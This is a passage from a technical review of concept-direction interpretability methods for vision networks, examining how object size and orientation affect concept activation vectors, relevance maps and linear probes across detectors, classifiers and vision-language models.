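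Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues later found the same ranking in a different network, ResNet50, using a similar score. For directions with one weight per channel, the share of positive attribution that fell on the object was 22.5 per cent with mask training, 18.6 per cent for classifier CAVs and 15.5 per cent for pattern CAVs. Their maps multiply the activations by the direction's weights and involve no class score. They show where a direction is active, whereas the maps of Motzkus and colleagues also depend on what the detector used. The agreement suggests that the ranking comes at least partly from the directions themselves. Even with mask training, more than three quarters of the positive attribution fell outside the object.

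### Removing the highlighted pixels

A map can highlight the wheel without reflecting how the detector works. To test whether their maps were faithful to the detector, Motzkus and colleagues ranked the pixels of an image by their concept relevance for one detection, removed them in that order and recorded the detection's class score. If the map is faithful, the score should fall quickly. For "eye" and "wheel" in the SSD, it fell much faster than when they removed pixels at random.

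Pattern CAVs did especially well on this test, although they had localised the concepts poorly. Motzkus and colleagues suggest that pattern CAVs take in more context, so their maps highlight features that matter to the detection in general. If so, a map can score better by highlighting pixels outside the concept. A map of the whole bicycle should score higher than a perfect map of its wheels, because removing the whole bicycle weakens the detection more. The test can show that the highlighted pixels matter to the detector, but it is no evidence that they matter because of the wheel.

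Removing pixels in the order ranked by Net2Vec's maps lowered the class score about as much in the first steps, but the score then stayed noticeably higher, particularly for feat.17, one of the earlier layers tested. The researchers explain that Net2Vec found no suitable direction in that layer, and that in other layers it gave negative relevance to features outside the concept. This put the rest of the object at the bottom of the ranking, so pixels with little information were removed before it.

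A second version of the test measured how much of the layer's relevance remained along the concept direction as pixels were removed. The share outside the direction rose towards 100 per cent, and localisation scores fell steeply in the first steps. Motzkus and colleagues took this as evidence that the maps are faithful to the concept's encoding in the layer. The result does show that the pixel map and the projected relevance correspond, which the loss of conservation could have put in doubt. But a direction that represented road surfaces would give the same result, as long as its maps highlighted the road.

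### People, surfboards and stop signs

Motzkus and colleagues also used the method to look for unwanted correlations. In COCO's photographs, people often appear with particular objects, and a detector might learn to treat those objects as evidence for a person. To check this, they fitted Net2Vec vectors for several concepts, including "surfboard", "skis" and "stop sign", and computed maps for single detections of the class "person". The maps showed positive relevance on all three objects, and the researchers concluded that the detector uses them to find people.

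Context effects of this kind are plausible. Bach and colleagues had already noticed that blue sky seemed to contribute to the recognition of aeroplanes in an older type of classifier. But positive relevance on a surfboard is weak evidence that the surfboard helped identify a person in particular. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) found that LRP explanations do not discriminate between classes, so the surfboard might also receive positive relevance in a map for "dog".

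An image region can have strongly positive relevance for a class that the network rejects. In an experiment with handwritten digits, Bach and colleagues computed how much each part of an image of a "2" contributed to a network's score for "6". The lower part of the digit received strongly positive relevance because a 6 also has ink there, even though the total score for "6" was negative.

Projecting onto the "surfboard" direction also selects relevance that resembles a surfboard, so the remaining relevance is expected to lie on the board. The more important questions are how large it is compared with the relevance on the person, and whether the person's score falls when the board is removed. Motzkus and colleagues report no such removal test. By contrast, *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection* (Dreyer, 2023) used concept-specific maps to find context biases and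 then verified the findings by interacting with the model. The "person" maps are a reason to run such a test on surfboards, skis and stop signs.

### Sorting wheels by concept usage

The central result uses the projection to rank images. Motzkus and colleagues compared the relevance at a layer with and without the projection, which gives each image a concept usage ratio. They describe the ratio in words and give no formula. One version that fits the description is

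$$\rho=\frac{\sum_p \lvert R_p\cdot\hat v\rvert}{\sum_p \lVert R_p\rVert},$$

where $R_p$ is the relevance vector at grid position $p$. It runs from 0, when no relevance lies along the direction, to 1, when all of it does. In the wheel example, the large wheel has a ratio of 0.98 and the small wheel 0.18.

The researchers sorted images of wheels by this ratio at feat.21, the tenth convolutional layer in the usual numbering of VGG16. They did this separately for the CAV, the pattern CAV and the Net2Vec vector. Images with similar ratios showed wheels of similar size and orientation on similar types of vehicle. Net2Vec tended to favour large wheels, which the researchers attribute to the resolution of its training masks.

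They argue from this that fitted concept directions in general learn "single illustrations" of a concept that are consistent in size, orientation and context, and do not fully represent the concept. They question whether global concept vectors can encode a concept's meaning at all. If they are right, a low ratio for an aircraft wheel is stronger evidence about the vector than about the detector.

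The published evidence for this is thin. The paper shows the sorting for one concept in one layer, and the researchers judged by eye how similar neighbouring images were. They report no correlation between the ratio and the area of the wheel, which they could have computed from Broden's masks. Size, orientation and vehicle type are also correlated in photographs. Aircraft wheels usually take up a small part of the picture, and bicycles often appear from the side, so the sorted images would still look grouped by vehicle even if the ratio depended on size alone.

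Any score that depends on size will place wheels of similar size next to each other, so even a perfect grouping would not show that a direction has learned a single illustration. To show that the direction misses the wheels at the bottom of the ranking, the researchers would have to compare those wheels' scores with the scores of activations without wheels.

A low ratio can also mean that the detector did not use the wheel. COCO has a class for chairs, and a detector can recognise an office chair by its seat and backrest. If the castors receive almost no relevance, almost none will remain after the projection, however well the direction captures them. The same may be true of an airliner, whose wings and fuselage probably identify it better than its landing gear.

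Even when the detector uses every wheel, the size of the wheel can change the ratio, because the denominator includes relevance from the rest of the image. Suppose a direction keeps 98 per cent of the relevance on any wheel and 10 per cent elsewhere. If the wheels carry 40 per cent of the relevance in a close-up of a bicycle and 4 per cent in a picture of an aircraft, the ratios are 0.45 and 0.14. The bicycle ranks far above the aircraft even though the direction keeps the same share of the relevance on both kinds of wheel.

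Restricting the ratio to the wheel itself would remove this effect. Concept Relevance Propagation can already sum relevance over a chosen region, and Broden's masks would supply the regions. But the ratio would still depend on which channels hold the relevance. Along the direction (1, 3), which gives both kinds of wheel the same score, the ratio is 0.32 for the large wheel and 0.95 for the small one. The ratios can therefore differ even when a direction captures both instances equally well.

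Surroundings can have a similar effect. In the earlier gravel example, a wheel raised channel 1 by one unit and gravel raised both channels by two. Suppose the detector subtracts channel 2 from channel 1, and the CAV points in the same direction, (1, −1). A wheel then adds 1 to the detector's output on either surface. On a smooth road the relevance is (1, 0) and the ratio is 0.71. On gravel the relevance is (3, −2), because the two channels partly cancel, and the ratio rises to 0.98. Ranking images by this ratio would separate them by road surface, even though the detector finds the wheel equally well on both and the CAV matches the detector's calculation exactly.

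The conclusion could still be right. The directions may well miss wheels that are small or seen at unusual angles, as the wheel example with its unbalanced probe set illustrates. But the sorting would look much the same if the directions captured those wheels, so it can't be used to tell whether they do.

No later study appears to have repeated the sorting with other concepts or detectors. The nearest independent evidence comes from Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, who ranked images of cars by how closely their activations matched a direction. The top-ranked cars for the classifier CAV differed markedly in size from those for the direction trained on masks. The ranking uses only activations, so whether the network used the car for its output cannot explain the difference. Because the preferred size depends on the fitting method, it is also harder to attribute all of the size effect to the network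 or the linear claim. However, they show only the top few images for one concept, and their measure sums over positions, so car size affects it directly.

Mikriukov (2023) used local concept embeddings, which give each image its own concept vector, and found that the assumptions behind a single global vector often fail. This result supports the conclusion about wheels without relying on relevance, but Mikriukov also co-authored the wheel study. Newer methods still build maps from one vector per concept, including *ConEx* (2026), whose vectors are effectively pattern CAVs.

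## Object size

The sorted wheels in Motzkus and colleagues' study do not show whether a direction fitted to large instances misses small ones. A more direct test is to fit a direction, measure how well it finds near and distant instances separately, and compare it with directions fitted to a single size. Schwalbe (2021), in *Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings*, tested parts of the human body this way and concluded that networks represent them in mostly the same way at every size. The later wheel study, also from Continental and the University of Bamberg, reached almost the opposite conclusion.

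### Estimating how near a person is

Schwalbe tested AlexNet and VGG16, which are classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Schwalbe also tested Mask R-CNN, a larger network trained on COCO that detects and outlines objects. The concepts were leg, arm, foot, hand and eye. COCO marks keypoints such as wrists and ankles on many of the people in its images but doesn't outline body parts, so Schwalbe drew a line between keypoints for each leg and arm, and a dot for each foot, hand and eye.

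COCO's photographs don't include distances, so Schwalbe estimated each person's height in pixels from the gaps between keypoints. Artists' rules of proportion relate the face to the whole body, and archaeologists' formulas relate single long bones to height. Every visible pair of keypoints gives an estimate. Schwalbe kept the largest estimate, because a limb that points towards the camera looks shorter than it is. The method assumes standard proportions and a height of 1.7 metres. It produced an estimate for about 46 per cent of the person annotations.

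The size categories are based on a person's estimated height as a share of the image height, after padding the image to a square. "Far" people measure 20 to 38 per cent, "middle" people 38 to 71 per cent and "close" people 71 to 133 per cent, so some close people extend beyond the image. For each body part, every category had more than 10,000 training annotations and 300 test annotations.

These categories cover a narrower range of sizes than their names suggest. If the squared image covers 60 degrees vertically, a person 1.7 metres tall fills a fifth of its height from about 7 metres away. At 50 metres, the same person fills only 3 per cent, and Schwalbe discarded people that small. The results therefore don't extend to the distant pedestrians that a driving system has to detect.

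### One direction for all sizes

Like Net2Vec, Schwalbe's method learns one weight per channel to reproduce a mask. Net2Vec's original settings had failed on object parts, with an average IoU below 0.05, which a mask that marks every pixel can also reach. Schwalbe dropped the activation threshold, which made no noticeable difference, and changed the optimiser, the batch size, the learning rate and the loss that training minimises. The new loss, called the Dice loss, treats each image separately:

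$$\ell = 1-\frac{2\sum_p M_pL_p}{\sum_p M_p+\sum_p L_p},$$

where $M_p$ is the predicted mask at pixel $p$ and $L_p$ the true one.

In all three networks, Schwalbe first fitted a direction to people of all sizes and tested it separately on far, middle and close people. The IoU differed between sizes, but by no more than Schwalbe expected from the metric, since the same error lowers IoU more on a small mask than on a large one. Schwalbe gave no figure for this expected effect, so the differences could include a modest bias against far people.

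The second test avoids this problem by comparing two directions on people of the same size. If a network represented far legs differently from nearer ones, a direction fitted only to far legs should detect them better than a direction fitted to all sizes. Schwalbe tried this only in AlexNet and VGG16, where training on one size sometimes gave worse results on that size than training on all sizes. Schwalbe concluded that the sizes must share at least part of their representation. A lack of data probably doesn't explain the worse results, since each direction has only a few hundred weights. But training ran for at most five passes through the images, so the smaller single-size sets also allowed fewer training steps, which might explain small differences.

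Schwalbe also replaced the single weight per channel with wider filters matched to the size of each body part, because one grid position might hold only texture. The wider filters improved results somewhat but rarely changed which layer worked best.

### How far apart the directions are

In the best layers, the single-size directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the all-sizes direction (an angle below about 46 degrees), and "far" deviated most. These directions are clearly related, since two random directions in a layer with 256 channels typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.06. But directions for different concepts can be just as similar. In AlexNet, Fong and Vedaldi found a similarity of 0.73 between "dog" and "horse" and 0.81 between "dog" and "cat". They fitted their directions differently, so the comparison is rough.

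Near and far directions could also differ much more from each other than from the all-sizes direction. For example, two perpendicular directions each have a cosine of 0.71 with their average. Schwalbe published no cosines between the single-size directions, but a second result limits how far apart they can be. The closest weighted sum of the three, found by least squares, never had a cosine above 0.95 with the all-sizes direction, so the two were always at least 18 degrees apart.

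Let $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$ be the single-size directions and $a$ the all-sizes direction, all of length 1. The three cosines with $a$ add up to more than 2.1, and the part of $a$ that the three directions can reproduce has a length of at most 0.95. Therefore

$$\lVert u_1+u_2+u_3\rVert \ge \frac{2.1}{0.95}\approx 2.21 .$$

The square of this length is 3 plus twice the sum of the three pairwise cosines, so they average at least 0.31, which corresponds to an angle of about 72 degrees. The published figures are consistent with single-size directions that are this far apart or much closer together.

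A large angle between two concept directions doesn't always reduce accuracy much. Suppose the noise is equal in every direction and a direction fitted to far legs separates them from background with 97.7 per cent accuracy. A direction 46 degrees away keeps 70 per cent of the distance between the two groups' averages and still reaches about 92 per cent accuracy. One direction can therefore capture several sizes even if each size has a better direction of its own. Mikriukov's local concept embeddings form separate clusters for near, middle and distant cars, but for the same reason these clusters don't rule out a shared direction.

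Schwalbe took the 0.95 limit as a sign that training on single sizes loses some information. But the all-sizes training set apparently also included people outside the three categories, such as those who were very close or whose height the method could not estimate. No combination of the three directions can be expected to reproduce the effect of including them.

### How the grid creates a size effect

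The way researchers fit and score a concept direction can make a network appear to represent large wheels better than small ones, even if it represents both identically. Suppose each grid position covers 16 by 16 pixels, as in the last convolutional layer of VGG16. If we treat wheels as squares, a wheel 32 pixels wide fills 4 grid positions and one 128 pixels wide fills 64.

| | 32-pixel wheel | 128-pixel wheel |
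|---|---|---|
| Cells filled | 4 | 64 |
| IoU if the predicted mask is one cell off | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| Best possible IoU if the wheel lies half a cell off the grid in both directions | 0.50 | 0.81 |

The number of cells an object covers affects how much it counts in training. In a loss that adds up errors pixel by pixel, such as Net2Vec's, the large wheel counts 16 times as much as the small one. A training set with 16 small wheels for each large one would give both sizes equal weight. Schwalbe noted that the large number of distant people in COCO may roughly make up for their smaller masks.

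The Dice loss removes the imbalance between images but not within an image. Completely missing the only wheel in an image gives a loss of 1, whatever the wheel's size. If both wheels appear in the same image, missing only the small one gives a loss of 0.03, and missing only the large one gives 0.89.

The other two rows of the table concern scoring. When shifted by one cell, the small mask overlaps the true one in 2 of their combined 6 cells, and the large mask in 56 of 72. The last row shows that even a perfect direction gets a lower score on small wheels when the mask is made of whole cells. Schwalbe smoothed the masks by interpolating between cells, which reduces this problem. But the width of the lines marking legs and arms was only 2.5 per cent of the person's height. In the 224-pixel images used for AlexNet and VGG16, that is 1 to 2 pixels for far people and 4 to 7 for close ones, so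 a far leg would get a lower IoU than a close one even if the direction captured both equally well.

### Small objects in current networks

Newer models also divide images into cells. Vision-language models, for example, turn an image into a limited number of tokens. Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe*, gave 12 of these models an image and an example of a target and asked for the centre of every instance. Recall rose with the target's width in tokens. The width at which a model found half of the targets ranged from below 0.3 tokens to 1.28 across models.

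One of the models, Gemini 3.8, lets the user change the number of tokens without changing the pixels. At its three settings, it found 44, 54 and 71 per cent of targets 8 pixels wide. The targets were identical each time, so at least part of the size effect comes from how finely the model divides the image. However, the test measures the models' answers, and a model can fail to report an object that a direction in one of its layers would capture.

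Open-vocabulary detectors, which find objects that the user names in text, come closer to testing concept directions. They score each image region by how closely its vector matches the text vector, which therefore acts as a concept direction not fitted to masks. *Confidence Scores in Open-Vocabulary Detection Are a Biased Mixture* (Soon and Hsieh, 2026) compared objects of different sizes in eight COCO categories, keeping the text fixed within each category. In GroundingDINO, the average score was 0.18 for objects smaller than 32 by 32 pixels, 0.32 for medium ones and 0.52 for those of at least 96 by 96. Scores also rose with object size in two other detectors.

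Small objects were also harder to separate from false detections, which is better evidence than their lower scores that concept directions capture them less well. Soon and Hsieh calculated average precision within each size group and found 0.43 for small objects and 0.70 for large ones.

Soon and Hsieh attribute the lower scores to noise. A region's vector is an average over its pixels, and an average over fewer pixels is less reliable, so it tends to point further from the text vector. In their formula, the expected loss of score is inversely proportional to the area. For typical areas of 500, 4,000 and 30,000 pixels, the score should therefore rise about eight times as much from small to medium objects as from medium to large ones. In GroundingDINO, it rose by 0.14 from small to medium and by 0.20 from medium to large. Noise is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, although the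 detectors pass the raw similarity through further learned steps, which could distort the pattern.

Other studies fit linear readouts to image encoders, which are networks that turn an image into vectors for other systems to use. In *PixelUp*, Singh, Nihal and Hoskere (2026) trained linear readouts to outline objects from the frozen features of one such encoder, DINOv3 (*DINOv3*, 2025), and varied only how they filled in the space between patches. Smooth interpolation adds no information, but it raised one version's average IoU from 59.9 to 64.8 per cent on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes in which traffic lights cover 0.19 per cent of the pixels. On Pascal VOC, where the foreground typically covers 23 per cent of an image, it raised the average only from 85.3 to 87.5 per cent.

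*LoftUp* (2025), which introduced another method for refining features, attributes the larger gains on Cityscapes to the dataset's many small objects. But the error before interpolation was also higher on Cityscapes. Interpolation removed 12 per cent of that error, compared with 15 per cent on Pascal VOC, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of object size.

Averaging over the whole image doesn't always hide small objects. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) used linear regression to recover objects' positions from DINOv3's features. With the encoder's single vector for the whole image, the regression explained 87 per cent of the variation in position for small animals and 89 per cent for large objects. Using the average of the patch vectors instead raised the figure to 91 per cent for the animals and lowered it to 77 per cent for the large objects. An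 untrained network of the same design reached only 17 per cent for the animals, so training accounts for most of this ability. However, locating an object is a different task from recognising it, and linear probes in driving scenes are less accurate for more distant objects.

Training on images at varied scales seems to help networks handle differences in object size. *What DINO saw* (2026) compared versions of an encoder trained with and without such variation, and only the versions trained with it kept heads and bodies distinct at different input resolutions. *QLIP* (2025) argues that CLIP, an encoder trained to match images with text at one fixed resolution, became biased towards medium-sized features. Apparently nobody has repeated Schwalbe's comparison of single-size and all-sizes directions in encoders like these.

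### Why the wheel study reached a different answer

Schwalbe's study provides better evidence on size because it measured each person's size and tested the same direction on every category. Motzkus and colleagues judged by eye which wheels ended up next to each other. The studies differ in several ways that affect the result, so both could still be right about what they examined.

Other features change with size more for wheels than for legs. A far leg has much the same shape as a near one and is still attached to a person, but a small wheel in a photograph may belong to an aircraft or an office chair, with a different design and surroundings. A direction fitted mostly to bicycle wheels might miss such a wheel at any size.

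The SSD in the wheel study is built on VGG, but it was trained to detect objects, whereas Schwalbe's VGG16 was trained to classify whole images. The standard SSD design predicts its smallest boxes from the tenth convolutional layer and larger ones from later layers. Training may therefore have shaped the tenth layer, where Motzkus and colleagues sorted their wheels, differently for small and large objects.

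Schwalbe also tested the tenth layer of VGG16, but the cosines above 0.7 come from the best layers, which were generally later. Each position in the tenth layer draws on a window of 92 by 92 pixels. A 32-pixel wheel fits with room for its surroundings, which can help to identify it, but a 128-pixel wheel doesn't fit. In the last convolutional layer, the window is 196 pixels wide, so either wheel fits. A direction could therefore depend on size much more in the tenth layer than in the last.

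The measures also differ. Schwalbe measured whether a direction finds the body part, while the concept usage ratio also depends on how much the detector relies on the rest of the image. Motzkus and colleagues trained their Net2Vec vectors with a pixel-by-pixel loss, which favours large instances. Refitting the wheel vector with the Dice loss, and comparing small wheels with non-wheel positions in the same layer, would show how much of Net2Vec's bias towards large wheels comes from the fit.

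## Orientation and pose

In these studies, size was only a source of variation that should not affect a direction for "wheel". Orientation can also be a concept in its own right. A driving system has to detect pedestrians whichever way they face, but it also has to determine which way that is, because someone facing the road may be about to cross. A tester can therefore run two tests, and a network can pass either one and fail the other. The first checks whether a linear readout can recover an object's orientation, and the second checks whether the concept direction for the object still captures it after it turns.

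Some rotations change an object's appearance more than others. Rotating a photograph of a wheel seen from the side barely changes how the wheel looks, because its outline is a circle. Turning the wheel itself away from the camera flattens the circle into an ellipse, until only the tread is visible. A full description of pose needs three angles: azimuth (which side faces the camera), elevation (how far the camera looks down on the object) and rotation within the image. *Two Global Crops Suffice* (2026) tests image encoders by training a separate linear classifier for each angle.

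### Turning an object in activation space

Suppose a layer has three channels and the background leaves all of them at zero. The table shows three ways the layer could represent an object turned by an angle θ.

| Activation of the object | Can linear readouts report the angle? | Can one direction capture the object at every angle? |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0) | No | Yes |
| (2, cos θ, sin θ) | Yes | Yes |
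| (0, cos θ, sin θ) | Yes | No |

Suppose an object at angle θ produces the activation (2, cos θ, sin θ), so that orientation adds its own component. The direction (1, 0, 0) gives the object a score of 2 at every angle, and the other two channels encode the angle. Two linear regressions can recover the angle, one for the cosine and one for the sine. *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations* (2026) tests encoders for rotation this way.

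If an object at angle θ produces the activation vector (0, cos θ, sin θ), turning the object changes how strongly the second and third channels respond to it. A direction fitted to objects at 0 degrees is (0, 1, 0), so an object's score along that direction is cos θ.

| Angle | 0° | 60° | 90° | 180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |

The background scores 0, so the object scores the same as the background at 90 degrees and lower than the background at 180 degrees. A threshold halfway between 0 and 1 detects the object only within 60 degrees of its original orientation in either direction, which is a third of the full circle.

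Adding objects at other angles to the probe set makes the problem worse. Cos θ and sin θ both average to zero over all angles, so the object's mean activation equals the background's and the pattern CAV vanishes. With 100 objects at random angles, the CAV would have a length of about 0.1 and point in an arbitrary direction. No other method of fitting a direction can help, because every direction scores the object at or below the background for at least half of the angles. The layer still encodes whether the object is present, since the sum of the squared channels is 1 for the object and 0 for the background.

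The earlier wheel example failed in the same way because the background lay midway between large and small wheels. In general, a single direction can capture every orientation only if the object's activations share something that the background lacks.

A linear concept direction may work at every angle even if the activations share only a weak common component, provided the probe set covers the angles. Suppose the activation at angle θ is (0.5, cos θ, sin θ). A pattern CAV fitted only at 0 degrees is (0.5, 1, 0), which gives a score of −0.75 at 180 degrees. A pattern CAV fitted equally to all angles is (0.5, 0, 0), which gives a score of 0.25 at every angle. In this case, the failure at 180 degrees comes from the probe set, not the network.

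Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Group Equivariance Meets Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained autoencoders on synthetic images and found that a single matrix could explain how the activations changed as the images rotated. All three representations in the table fit that description. If the matrix $R$ preserves lengths, a direction $v$ gives every activation the same score before and after the turn exactly when

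$$Rv=v .$$

The direction (1, 0, 0) satisfies this equation when the activations are (2, cos θ, sin θ), but no direction satisfies it for every rotation when there are only the cosine and sine channels. Knowing that activations rotate in an orderly way is therefore not enough to tell whether a single direction works for an object at every orientation.

### Rotated feature detectors

*Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a mechanism that could make concept directions specific to one pose. Many channels in InceptionV1, an ImageNet classifier, are rotated copies of one another. One family consists of ten curve detectors, each responding to curves at a different orientation, and there are similar families for lines and edges. When the image rotates, the response moves from one member of the family to the next.

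A direction fitted to objects at one orientation would put its weight on the detectors that respond there and miss the object once it turns. This failure comes from the fit, because a direction with equal weight on all ten detectors responds to the object at every orientation, provided the background does not activate them. InceptionV1 sets negative values to zero after each convolution, so the detectors' outputs cannot cancel when added, as cos θ and sin θ can.

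However, spreading the weight equally over ten channels reduces the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, if exactly one detector responds and each channel carries independent noise of the same size. A fitting method that maximises accuracy may therefore give more weight to the most common orientations, as it did to the common wheel size in the earlier example.

The network itself also combines rotated detectors. Olah and colleagues found that curve detectors of all orientations fed into circle detectors, which don't depend on rotation. In the middle layers, rotated copies became less prominent and mirrored pairs more common. A detector for dog heads facing left and one for dog heads facing right fed into a third that responded to both. A direction for "dog" could therefore depend on pose in some layers of a network but not in others.

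Olah and colleagues warn that researchers doing this kind of qualitative work may fool themselves. They chose some examples for their clarity, and the copies may not be exact. They did test one prediction by training a new network in which half of the channels had 16 rotated copies by design. It learned counterparts of several families from InceptionV1, including the curve detectors, so the families are probably real. However, they didn't fit a concept direction to these families, and the point about negative values doesn't apply to transformers, which many current encoders are.

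### Orientation in current encoders

Newer studies find that much information about rotation within the image can be read linearly. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) rotated handwritten characters by 10 to 90 degrees in steps of ten, then trained a linear classifier to identify the angle from the encoder's pooled vectors for the original and rotated images. The classifier was right 93 per cent of the time with DINOv2, 83 per cent with CLIP and 78 per cent with SigLIP, compared with 11 per cent for guessing. DINOv2 is a predecessor of DINOv3 and also learns from images without labels. SigLIP, like CLIP, is trained on images with captions.

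Probes detect that an object has turned more reliably than they identify how far. *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) probed the final layer of three vision-language models for the rotation between two views. The scores were balanced accuracies adjusted for chance, a scale that normally runs from 0 for guessing to 100 for perfect classification. Probes scored 100 on whether the object had turned at all, 15 to 32 on the coarse angle and 13 to 16 on the exact angle. The models' own answers scored 17 to 19 points lower than the probes on coarse angles, so the models did not use all the available information.

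Mason, Gjølbye and colleagues (2025) studied rotation in depth in *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems*. They showed encoders pairs of images and trained a small nonlinear classifier to tell whether the second image showed the first object turned or its mirror image. Accuracy usually peaked in the intermediate layers and fell towards the last. Encoders trained without class labels generally did better than one trained to classify, perhaps because classifying objects rarely requires information about pose. When block figures could turn freely, only the largest version of DINOv3 could do the task at all, at around its 18th layer.

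Mason and colleagues also rotated one block figure through a full turn and used principal component analysis to plot the activations along their two main axes of variation. The points formed a smooth circle that followed the angle in layer 16 of the largest DINOv2 and DINOv3 models, but not in layer 3. The circle resembles the cosine and sine example, but principal component analysis subtracts the mean activation first. The representations (2, cos θ, sin θ) and (0, cos θ, sin θ) would therefore produce the same circle, although only the first has a direction that can capture the object at every angle.

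In a larger comparison of 31 models on 125 objects, *PoseBench* (Yeasmin, Wyatt and Lian, 2026) rendered each object from 162 known angles and ranked these views by how well their patches matched a new image of the same object. If features follow pose, the views closest in angle should rank first. About 8 per cent of the top five views were more than 90 degrees off when the new image was another rendering, compared with 44 per cent when it was a real photograph.

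The best layer also tended to be later for photographs than for renderings. For renderings, it was around 45 per cent of the way through the network in 22 of the 31 models, while for photographs it was usually at about 70 per cent or at the end. Yeasmin and colleagues interpret this shift as a trade-off between sensitivity to pose and robustness to changes in appearance. Their ranking compares only views of the same object, so a component common to all views would raise every match and barely change the order. The ranking therefore cannot show whether such a component exists, and neither can the circle.

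The two studies got different results for masked autoencoders, which learn by reconstructing hidden parts of an image. Mason and colleagues found that these models failed the mirror task in every layer, but in PoseBench one of them ranked the renderings best for 41 of the 125 objects. The studies used different tasks and also processed the activations differently. Mason and colleagues averaged the patch vectors over the image, which may have removed pose information held in individual patches, while Yeasmin and colleagues matched the vectors patch by patch.

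### Pedestrians and bicycles in simulated traffic

*Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* directly compares averaged and more local activations. The researchers used the driving simulator CARLA to make sets of images that were identical except for one property. One orientation task varied whether a pedestrian moved left or right, and the other did the same for a bicycle. Other sets varied whether a pedestrian or traffic barrel was present, how many there were, which of a truck's indicators was on, and which side of the road a pedestrian was using. The objects were 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 metres away, except in the side-of-the-road set, where the distances started at 10 metres.

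The researchers tested five models with fewer than 4 billion parameters, one of them in two versions. Three were general-purpose models (Ovis2.5, InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL), one had extra training in spatial reasoning and one in driving. In each model, a vision encoder processes the image, a projector converts the encoder's output into input for the language model, and the language model produces the answer. The researchers trained linear probes on every layer, separately for each distance, with 400 images per class for most tasks, and tested them on 50 images per class from a different simulated town.

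One set of probes used the average over all image patches. This average can reveal orientation only if individual patches encode it, because a pedestrian facing left and one facing right have the same parts in mirrored order. For the orientation and position tasks, the researchers also averaged the left and right parts of the image separately and joined the two vectors. The joined vector keeps enough of the layout to show, for instance, which side of the body the face is on.

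The table shows how much worse the results at 5 metres are for orientation than for presence, as ranges over the six model versions. The encoder column shows the same pattern as whole-image averages. The language-model column uses only the last token, from which the model produces its answer.

| Task | Probe on last encoder layer | Probe on last language-model layer | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
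| Is a pedestrian present? | 93–100% | 95–100% | 87–100% |
| Which way is the pedestrian walking? | 56–71% | 61–67% | 45–53% |
| Which way is the bicycle moving? | 70–86% | 75–87% | 38–50% |

In two of the models, the encoder probe found no reliable sign of the pedestrian's orientation, because with 100 test images an accuracy below about 60 per cent could easily be chance. The probe did better on bicycles, probably because they are larger. Even for bicycles, the models' own answers were at or below chance, although a linear probe on the last token was at least 75 per cent accurate. The study calls this a cognitive failure, as opposed to a perceptual failure, in which the information never reaches the last layer in linear form.

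Keeping the left and right averages separate let probes recover orientation at 5 metres from the encoder's middle layers, quite well for the bicycle and to some extent for the pedestrian, especially in Ovis2.5 and Qwen3-VL. The pedestrian result worsened through the remaining layers. In InternVL3.5, much of the orientation information disappeared at the projector.

Averaged encoder activations held almost no information about which of the truck's indicators was on. At short distances, however, probe accuracy jumped from about 10 to 90 within one or two middle layers of the language model, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The language model had evidently computed the answer from the layout. Probe accuracy for orientation did not jump in this way, even where the encoder had kept the layout. The researchers therefore locate the main loss of orientation information in the language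 model at short range and in the encoder at long range.

The researchers also tried to change the models' descriptions by adding the probe's direction to the activations. This worked in nearly every valid case for presence but didn't have the expected effect for orientation. The failure for orientation and the low similarity between the pedestrian and bicycle directions suggest that the models have no general direction for "facing left". The evidence comes only from simulated images, though, because the researchers saw no point in trying such weak orientation probes on real ones.

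### How distance affects the probes

Distance affected the other concepts too. Probes detected a pedestrian or barrel almost perfectly up to 20 metres in the later encoder layers and less well from 30 metres. Counting got worse with distance, and from 20 metres the encoder held too little information to tell which indicator was on. The side of the road a pedestrian was using remained detectable at much greater distances. Orientation detection fell to about chance from 20 metres, even for the bicycle and even with separate left and right averages.

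Averaging over image patches might explain part of the decline with distance. At 30 metres, the box around the pedestrian measured 49 by 92 pixels, or 0.2 per cent of the image, so the patches on the pedestrian contributed very little to the average. In Ovis2.5, the rescaled accuracy for a pedestrian at 50 metres improved by 32 per cent between the first and last layers of the language model. The language model receives the image only through the encoder, so the encoder must have passed on information that the probe could not recover from the averaged output. A direction fitted to near objects cannot explain the decline, because each distance had its own probe.

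### Does the object's direction survive turning?

Most of this evidence concerns reading an object's orientation from a network's activations. The evidence that a direction fitted to an object at some angles fails to detect it at others comes largely from visual inspection. Motzkus and colleagues judged by eye that their sorted wheels were grouped by orientation, and the circle in DINOv2 and DINOv3 was also identified visually. Mikriukov's local concept embeddings group people partly by pose and activity, but separate groups can still share a direction. None of these studies fitted a direction to an object at one set of angles and measured that direction's scores at another.

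Some indirect evidence suggests that directions can tolerate changes in pose. In *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?*, Nolting, Schild and colleagues (2026) fitted a direction for sex to camera-trap photographs of wild gorillas, which show the animals in many poses. They used a version of DINOv3 trained to recognise individuals. On gorillas the model had never seen, the direction reached an AUC of 0.91, while the difference between the male and female means reached only 0.77. But they didn't analyse pose, so the errors could still be concentrated in unusual views.

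The driving study provides a firmer limit, although its researchers did not use it this way. Take any direction and threshold, and suppose they capture a share $r_L$ of left-facing pedestrians and $r_R$ of right-facing ones. Using the same threshold to guess which way a pedestrian faces would give an accuracy of

$$\frac12+\frac{r_L-r_R}{2}.$$

This accuracy cannot exceed the accuracy $A$ of the best linear classifier for orientation, so the two capture rates can differ by at most $2A-1$. The limit is therefore tighter in layers where orientation is harder to classify linearly. If the probes were close to the best possible, the upper limit for the last encoder layer at 5 metres is 12 to 42 percentage points for pedestrians and 40 to 72 points for bicycles, depending on the model.

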